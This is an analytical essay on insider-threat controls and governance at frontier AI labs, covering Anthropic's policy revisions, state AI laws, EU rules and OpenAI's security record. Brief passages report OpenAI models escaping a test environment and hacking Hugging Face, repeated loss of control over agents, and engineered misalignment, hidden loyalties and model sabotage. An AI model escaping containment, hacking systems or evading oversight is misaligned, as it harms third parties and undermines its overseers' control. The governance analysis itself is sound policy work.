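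Anthropic narrowed the promise without necessarily removing any controls. In October 2024 it had published non-binding plans for ASL-3. Employees who needed the weights would get only temporary access, after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. The security team would plant fake weights as bait, search offices for listening devices and stage mock insider attacks. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it hard to copy very large files unnoticed. These measures would hinder a sophisticated insider too, but since the May change the policy has not required Anthropic to be prepared for one.

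### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old promise with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and the other sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason was competitive pressure. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

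The strictest insider standard Anthropic has written is on the industry list, so Anthropic recommends it without promising to meet it. The standard applies once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it requires that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects that this would require rules on how staff use models internally, backed by controls that hold against everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". No other safety framework described so far tries to restrain the chief executive in this way.

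Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with more detailed goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It will grade its progress in public and try not to weaken goals simply because it has failed to reach them.

The rewrite retained some promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic had a model past that threshold and clear evidence that no rival would soon have one, it would delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was contained. It would also delay if all its competitors could make such a case and it could not match them. Neither condition is likely to be met in a close race that includes a careless company, and Anthropic itself decides whether either is met.

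Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He still expects the policy to influence the company's actions somewhat. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside Anthropic, replies that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The essay concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, sees some value in a company being honest about its constraints instead of leaving commitments in place that it will not follow.

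The policy included the warning, so Anthropic did not break its own rules by changing them. But a researcher choosing between job offers, or a legislator deciding whether the industry needed regulation, might reasonably have given more weight to the main promise than to the exception.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI therefore keeps its requirements until a competitor releases such a system, while Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise before any competitor had forced it to. However, OpenAI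 itself judges whether its conditions are met, whereas Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve any risk report in which rivals' behaviour is a major part of the case for going ahead.

### What the 2026 risk reports say about insiders

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. The February 2026 report kept the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

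Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses at length models that might act against the company. It argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. That category would presumably include a hidden loyalty that an employee trained into a model. The report lists weight security and reviews of code changes among the defences against a misaligned model, and these measures would also hinder a dishonest engineer.

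Public reports may never describe defences against insiders in much detail. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies give this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing it could show a malicious employee what to avoid. If Anthropic did so, a regulator could judge its insider controls but the public could not.

In November 2026, just before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. If the activated part is the one on automated AI research, Anthropic's recommendation about restraining even the chief executive now applies to its own models.

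### The internal brakes

Several people and bodies inside Anthropic could object to a weaker policy. How much they can do depends partly on who can remove them.

| Brake | Who can remove it | By what vote |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval of policy changes | The board | A board vote, in consultation with the Trust |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Probably the chief executive, for the person; the board, for the post | None for the person; a board vote for the post |
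| Staff reporting channels | The board, as far as the law allows | A board vote, in consultation with the Trust |
| Public-benefit status | The board and stockholders together | A board vote and a majority of voting stock, unless the charter requires more |
| The Trust's powers under the policy | The board | A board vote, in consultation with the Trust |
| The Trust's right to elect directors | Stockholders, without the trustees' consent | Under the 2023 design, a supermajority that grows over time; since the listing, the founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

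The Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to approve a model's development or release, reviews major contracts and receives reports of violations. The policy commits Anthropic to having this officer but provides no fixed term or protection against dismissal. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is also a co-founder. He would be harder to remove than an ordinary employee, but he has far more to lose if a safeguard delays a product.

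At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, so the same two people can approve a model or stop it. The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) modelled a generic AI developer from public documents and found a related gap. The documents identified somebody who could widen the use of a model before an audit but nobody who could narrow it, though companies may have such a person without saying so.

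Staff can report suspected violations anonymously to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports, substantiated or not. In March 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its reporting rules, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, which OpenAI's exit agreements once did.

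These channels are useful against someone who ignores the policy, but much less so against an executive who proposes to change it, because a properly approved change is not a violation. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limitation, since it checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the results were good.

An employee who wants to challenge a decision also needs to know what it was based on. Under version 3.0, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the full risk reports. Version 3.4 guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees and gives the others a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Restricting access is a standard insider control, like the government's rule that clearance holders see only what their work requires, but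 it reduces the number of people who could notice a bad decision.

Anthropic's legal form also offers some protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors at an ordinary company who sacrificed profit for security would have to show how this helped stockholders in the end. Anthropic's directors have more freedom to make that choice, but there is little legal pressure on them to do so. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and at a listed company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts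 also defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

### The Trust and the founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most unusual of these checks. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial stake in the company. They hold Class T stock, which has almost no economic value but lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

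The trustees could therefore replace most of the directors if the board approved a change they opposed. The policy also gives the trustees more direct powers. Since April 2026 they have been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The board can remove these powers by amending the policy, but most of the directors who voted to do so would owe their seats to the trustees.

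The trustees' power is limited too. In the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could override them. The required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

According to the listing documents, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees receive Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that.

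OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to reverse a board decision in 2023, but Anthropic's employees could, if Mowshowitz is right, join the founders in voting down the Trust, which chooses most of the board. Employees who hold valuable shares might do so if directors chosen by the Trust tried to delay a profitable model. But many employees joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety, so they might instead refuse to side with the founders, which would leave the Trust's authority intact.

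Outside investors have less power than the founders. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). An investor who thinks a safeguard costs too much can sell those shares but cannot outvote the founders. A separate class of stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, ordinarily carries no vote. These voting arrangements make it easier for the founders to keep an expensive security measure but do not require them to.

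Mowshowitz also reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. On his account, the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it but wants any further restraint to apply across the industry. It also says it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. A director who proposed a long unilateral pause would have to argue against the business plan Anthropic had just presented to investors.

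### Correcting a rule and relaxing it

The case for letting Anthropic revise its policy is that some of the early rules were wrong. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had to deal with risks that did not exist when it was written but could emerge quickly. The first version required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later Anthropic concluded that this level of ability did not call for such strong safeguards. It had also promised a sixfold safety margin in computing power between its current models and a dangerous threshold, but its methods could not reliably estimate such a margin.

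Testing every three months was also a mistake. Anthropic found that the deadline led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It missed the deadline once, by three days, and then extended the interval to six months. A company that could never amend such rules would have to waste effort on them or quietly ignore them. State agencies revise their rules too, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is doing now that it has decades of operating data.

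A company may correct a rule because it does not serve its purpose, or relax one that still does because it has become inconvenient. It can describe either change as learning from experience, so outsiders need evidence other than its stated reasons to tell which it was.

Timing is the easiest evidence to obtain. Anthropic made the insider change eight days before a release that triggered the standard. It rewrote the policy in 2026 before it had faced the choice described in the rewrite, but perhaps not long before. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the danger of misaligned models. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model anyway, which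 suggests that it was not trying to escape that particular duty.

Outsiders can also ask what the company had learned since it wrote the rule. Anthropic drew on a year of testing for its 2024 changes. But its reasons for excluding more insiders concern how a weapons attack or sabotage by an AI would happen, and it could have given them seven months earlier, when it wrote the original footnote.

The best test of Greenblatt's accusation is whether Anthropic met the old standard the day before changing it. If its controls could already stop a sophisticated insider who was not working for a state, Anthropic did not need the change to release Claude Opus 4, and the accusation fails. An auditor could investigate this by counting the people who had access to the weights in May 2025 and testing the controls that applied to them. Anthropic did not say in its change log whether it met the old standard.

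A single change can also look reasonable when a series of them does not. Carlucci and colleagues warn of this in technical controls, where reviewers check each edit but nobody tracks how far the rules have drifted. If Anthropic were only correcting mistakes, some of its revisions should have made the rules stricter, and some did. It added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 it gave the Trust new powers and required itself to disclose redactions. But most additions since 2025 concern reporting and review, while the promises about what Anthropic would prevent have become weaker.

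A company can show good faith by accepting a cost that its policy does not require. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skill. The policy would have allowed the release, since none of its thresholds concerns hacking. Anthropic's leaders were evidently willing to give up some revenue for safety that month.

On this evidence, most of the 2024 changes to testing look like corrections. The insider change looks more like a relaxation, though an audit could show otherwise. The 2026 rewrite was a relaxation by Anthropic's own account, since the company still recommends safeguards for the whole industry that it will not promise to adopt alone. Anthropic may have been right that a unilateral pause would make the world less safe, but that argument is about competition, not a mistake in the old rule.

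Anthropic could make such changes easier to judge by announcing them a month in advance and having the Trust approve any that weaken a safeguard. State laws now require large developers to publish and justify important changes, but allow them to do so after the change has taken effect. If Anthropic had given a month's notice of its May 2025 change, Greenblatt could have asked his questions before Claude Opus 4 came out.

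## Laws and agreements that hold a company to its own published policy

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it. Anthropic and its competitors can still rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish and explain important changes. New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar rules. OpenAI also made agreements with two state attorneys general in 2025, and it cannot end the one with California without the state's consent.

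### Six ways to make a policy harder to rewrite

| Method | Effect on an executive who wants a weaker policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Outsiders can compare the old policy with the new one | California's SB 53 |
| Duty to justify changes | The company must put its reasons on record | SB 53 |
| Liability for breaking one's own policy | Quietly ignoring the policy can lead to a fine | SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
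| Outside audit | Someone from outside the company checks what staff actually do | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Veto held by someone else | The executive needs another person's consent | OpenAI's safety committee |
| Protected reporting by staff | Employees can tell the authorities with less risk to their jobs | SB 53 |

Only a veto can stop a policy change before it happens. A duty to publish relies on embarrassment and on the reactions of customers, recruits and legislators. Audits and staff reports mainly help expose a company that has kept its policy on paper but stopped following it.

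Fining a company for breaking its promises can backfire if the company can withdraw them without penalty, because its lawyers then have a reason to recommend promising less.

### What SB 53 requires on insiders

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Act, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. One is how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which includes theft or tampering by its own staff. Two others are how it manages the risks of using its models internally and how it makes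 sure that people follow the framework.

These clauses don't cover some insiders. As under the federal hacking law, a chief executive could claim to have authorised a harmful modification. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some serious misuse. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but only if the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight. The definition probably wouldn't cover an engineer personally directing an unreleased model to break into a bank.

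A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to give notice beforehand or obtain anyone's consent. The Act does not define "material", so the company is the first to decide whether a change qualifies. When Anthropic excluded more insiders in 2025, it called the change a minor revision to a footnote. A company that considered such a change minor might decide it did not have to justify it, though the attorney general could disagree.

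Companies can black out parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A blacked-out promise presumably still binds the company, and the attorney general could later compare the full text with what the company did.

The Act also requires the company to send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Late amendments made these assessments confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

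Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death, injury, or harm on the catastrophic scale. If an engineer copied a frontier model's weights and sold them abroad, the company might have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and breaking the company's own framework. A materially false statement about compliance is also a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

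### Protection for staff who report

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

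An employee who faces retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order, such as reinstatement, by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke this rule. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. These provisions help employees who could otherwise run out of savings before the lawsuit ends.

The Act requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Directors and officers receive the reports at least once a quarter, except that none of them receives a report that accuses them. An engineer can therefore report a chief executive to the board without the report automatically going to the chief executive.

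The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists. The late amendments removed contractors from it, although they too can have access to sensitive models. A researcher who works on something else and notices a security breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of SB 53 violations but not reports of dangerous decisions that are legal.

### What New York, Illinois and the EU add

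New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's. The main additions are a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, a dedicated state office to oversee developers, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new profession of AI auditor time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final Act requires companies only to describe how they use third parties.

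Audits could be particularly useful for insider controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checks on a model's behaviour from checks on the systems around it, such as access controls, logs and protection of weights. Access controls change more slowly than models, so an audit of them stays valid for longer. Auditors from other industries also know how to do much of this work, such as comparing a log of who opened the weights with a record of who approved the access. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks on AI companies mostly covered particular model capabilities and standard security certificates, with little evidence that anyone was auditing compliance with the companies' safety frameworks.

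Of these governments, only the EU addresses what insider controls must achieve. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately against security threats, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. The measures listed in the Code include background checks on employees and contractors who could access the model weights. A company can replace a listed measure with another, but the replacement must achieve the same objective.

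Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. Someone at the company must be responsible for checking whether its risk management is adequate, and the board must receive the results. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

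The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal power over OpenAI that they lack over most of its competitors, because a charity controlled the company. State law makes them responsible for ensuring that a charity's assets serve its purpose. When OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business, they could have gone to court to stop it. In October 2025, both officials agreed, with conditions, not to object to a revised plan.

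The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the charity's Safety and Security Committee can also require further safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

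The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that a contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the for-profit company but can attend its board meetings and see the same information as its directors.

OpenAI must tell California at least 21 days before the charity consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the charity's own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California's 21-day requirement does not cover changes to a security policy, although state officials could ask about them at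 the quarterly meetings that senior managers must offer them.

If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the attorney general can take the company to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines, but a judge could order OpenAI to comply. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* notes that both officials agreed not to object only if OpenAI met the conditions. The two parties can end the California agreement only together, so a future chief executive could not revise it the way Anthropic revised its policy.

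Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. Nobody outside knows what dangers prompted these requests, or whether any concerned security against insiders.

Critics doubt that the committee can do much more than this. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had any dedicated staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right. In September, Kolter was the only director of the charity who did not also sit on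 the company's board, although OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second such director.

### A chief executive drops the two-person rule

Suppose a company promises in its published framework that two employees will approve any access to unreleased weights. Researchers complain that waiting for the second approval slows them down. On 1 March the chief executive decides to end the rule.

SB 53 allows the chief executive to do this. The company has until 31 March to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. By then, employees may have been opening the weights on a single approval for a month. The security engineer who runs the approval system can complain to the attorney general, but the company has not broken the Act. The engineer would have special protection only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the change created a specific danger of catastrophe.

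If the chief executive drops the rule but leaves it in the published framework, the company is breaking its own policy. The engineer can then report a violation of the Act and has much stronger protection. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, but the Act does not specify how to count violations. If staff opened the weights 200 times on a single approval, a court might count one violation or 200.

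The chief executive could drop the second approval most easily if the framework promised only "strict access controls". The company could make the change the same afternoon without announcing it, and argue that its controls were still strict.

| Instrument | What the company must disclose | Who can object | How long it takes | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The new framework and a justification, if the change is material | Staff can report it; the attorney general can sue over a violation | Up to 30 days after the change | Up to $1 million per violation |
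| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | New York's authorities, over a violation | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315, audits from 2028 | Records that the auditor needs | An independent auditor | Up to about a year before the next audit | An adverse audit, and possibly a state penalty |
| EU Code, for signatories | The updated framework and the reasons for the change | The AI Office | Five business days after the company confirms the change | For a breach of the AI Act, up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
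| Attorneys general agreements, OpenAI only | Probably nothing to the states in advance | The safety committee can refuse approval | Before the change, with no fixed deadline | A court order; no set fine |

The EU would probably ask what replaced the second approval. The Code does not appear to require two-person approval, so a company could satisfy the AI Office with another control that protected the weights as well.

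OpenAI's safety committee could apparently refuse to consent to a change in the rule, whether or not the rule had been published. But the committee would first have to learn of the planned change, and management might argue that a change to an internal approval procedure was too minor to need its consent. Outsiders cannot tell who would be right without seeing the contract.

### Enforcement so far

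California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that its experts had judged this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

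In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This might make a simpler case, because it is easier to prove that a document is missing than that a safeguard is.

SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident of the year, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called this omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

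On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company. His office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

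The claims reported so far rest on two older bodies of law rather than on SB 53 or the 2025 agreement. These are California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Such penalties can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, partly under the same law.

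In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

The case concerns AI agents rather than disloyal employees, and no court has ruled on it yet. If Bonta wins on the deception claim, the same argument could apply to a company that advertised strict controls on its staff but did not have them. It would also cover promises made in blog posts or interviews but left out of the company's official framework.

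### Small fines and vague promises

A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in under half an hour. If skipping a security check let it release a model one day sooner, it could pay the fine and still profit. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. A company that is fined could also lose customers or a government contract, which might matter more than the money.

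The larger weakness is that the American laws do not set a minimum standard. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to describe its practices and follow its own plan, but do not require the plan to be good. A company could publish a weak rule on access to model weights, follow it perfectly and pass every compliance audit.

OpenAI may already have responded to this incentive. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older one also applies to models used inside the company, while the new one applies mostly to models released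 outside it. If only the new framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI could break some of its broader promises without risking a fine for breaking its own policy. The coalition has campaigned against OpenAI for some time, and a company may have innocent reasons to keep a short legal document separate from a longer technical one, but OpenAI's motive doesn't change what the state can enforce.

Detailed requirements also have drawbacks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems, because companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, but the danger they describe is real. Anthropic's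 first policy included a safety margin that nobody could measure reliably, and a law that copied it in 2023 would have imposed that margin on every large developer.

Published detail can also help attackers, so Delaney and colleagues want companies to report their insider safeguards to regulators in confidence. A regulator can still hold a company to a confidential plan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps the sensitive parts of nuclear plants' security plans secret, and operators still need its permission to weaken those plans. California could treat plans for protecting model weights the same way, although the state would need officials able to judge them.

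The objection that rules go out of date quickly also applies more to some controls than to others. Tests for dangerous capabilities may need rewriting every few months. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons has worked in much the same way since the Cold War, so a law that barred anyone from accessing model weights alone would probably last. Lawmakers would have to decide how to apply it to AI agents that handle the weights with no employee present.

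## OpenAI's security from 2023 to 2026: what competition does to controls

American law largely leaves AI companies to decide how strict their insider controls should be. Competition can push a company to tighten those controls to protect its secrets from theft, but also to drop controls that slow its researchers. OpenAI's record since 2023 contains evidence of both.

### The 2023 breach and the security memo

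Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and they believed he or she was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report that revealed the breach.

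Embarrassment seems a likelier motive for this silence than either fear, since a call to the FBI would not have slowed research. Without the FBI, OpenAI had no good way to check its belief about the hacker. SB 53 probably would not require OpenAI to report such a breach today, because it covers stolen weights and not stolen conversations.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, by his account for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. In a podcast interview that June, he said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive.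 He also said the company had told him that it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning because of the memo.

OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, disputed his description of the company's security. According to CryptoSlate, she said OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined. Outsiders have no documents that would settle which account is right.

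If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI punished someone for demanding better protection against theft, even though a race should encourage such protection. Its leaders may have thought no Chinese company was close enough to worry about. The Washington Times (2024) reports that a security official at an unnamed lab dismissed concerns about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The newspaper got this story third-hand, through Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies. The official's reported reasoning shows a poor understanding of espionage, since a thief has good reason to hide what he has stolen.

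### The tightening of 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025, summarising a Financial Times report), OpenAI tightened its controls on sensitive information and vetted staff more thoroughly over the following months. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless somebody approved a connection. Employees could see only the projects they had permission to join. While OpenAI was developing o1, for example, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

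This security work looks like a response to fear of theft, though DeepSeek's release did not start it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says the work began in 2024 and sped up after the release. Design & Reuse's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied it was responding to competition.

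The new controls also had little to do with the distillation that OpenAI alleged. A company can distil a model as a customer, without help from any employee. DeepSeek seems to have made OpenAI more worried about theft in general, including kinds that DeepSeek had not needed.

Some of these measures, such as fingerprint readers, take almost no time away from research. Limiting people to their own projects slows research more, because researchers can no longer ask colleagues on other projects how they solved similar problems. OpenAI accepted some delay to protect its secrets.

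### The warnings of 2026

OpenAI's tighter controls still left gaps. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had complained about security to OpenAI's leaders and board for years (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

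OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. By that account, the company protected what it most feared losing and left the rest open for convenience.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, blamed the race, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest adversaries. But some of the complaints date from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, when OpenAI had much less competition. Many start-ups give everyone access to nearly everything while they are small. OpenAI may have kept this habit as it grew, and competition then made it harder to change.

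In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in a case that shows how an insider might exploit such openness. According to a court filing, he used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has not been convicted.

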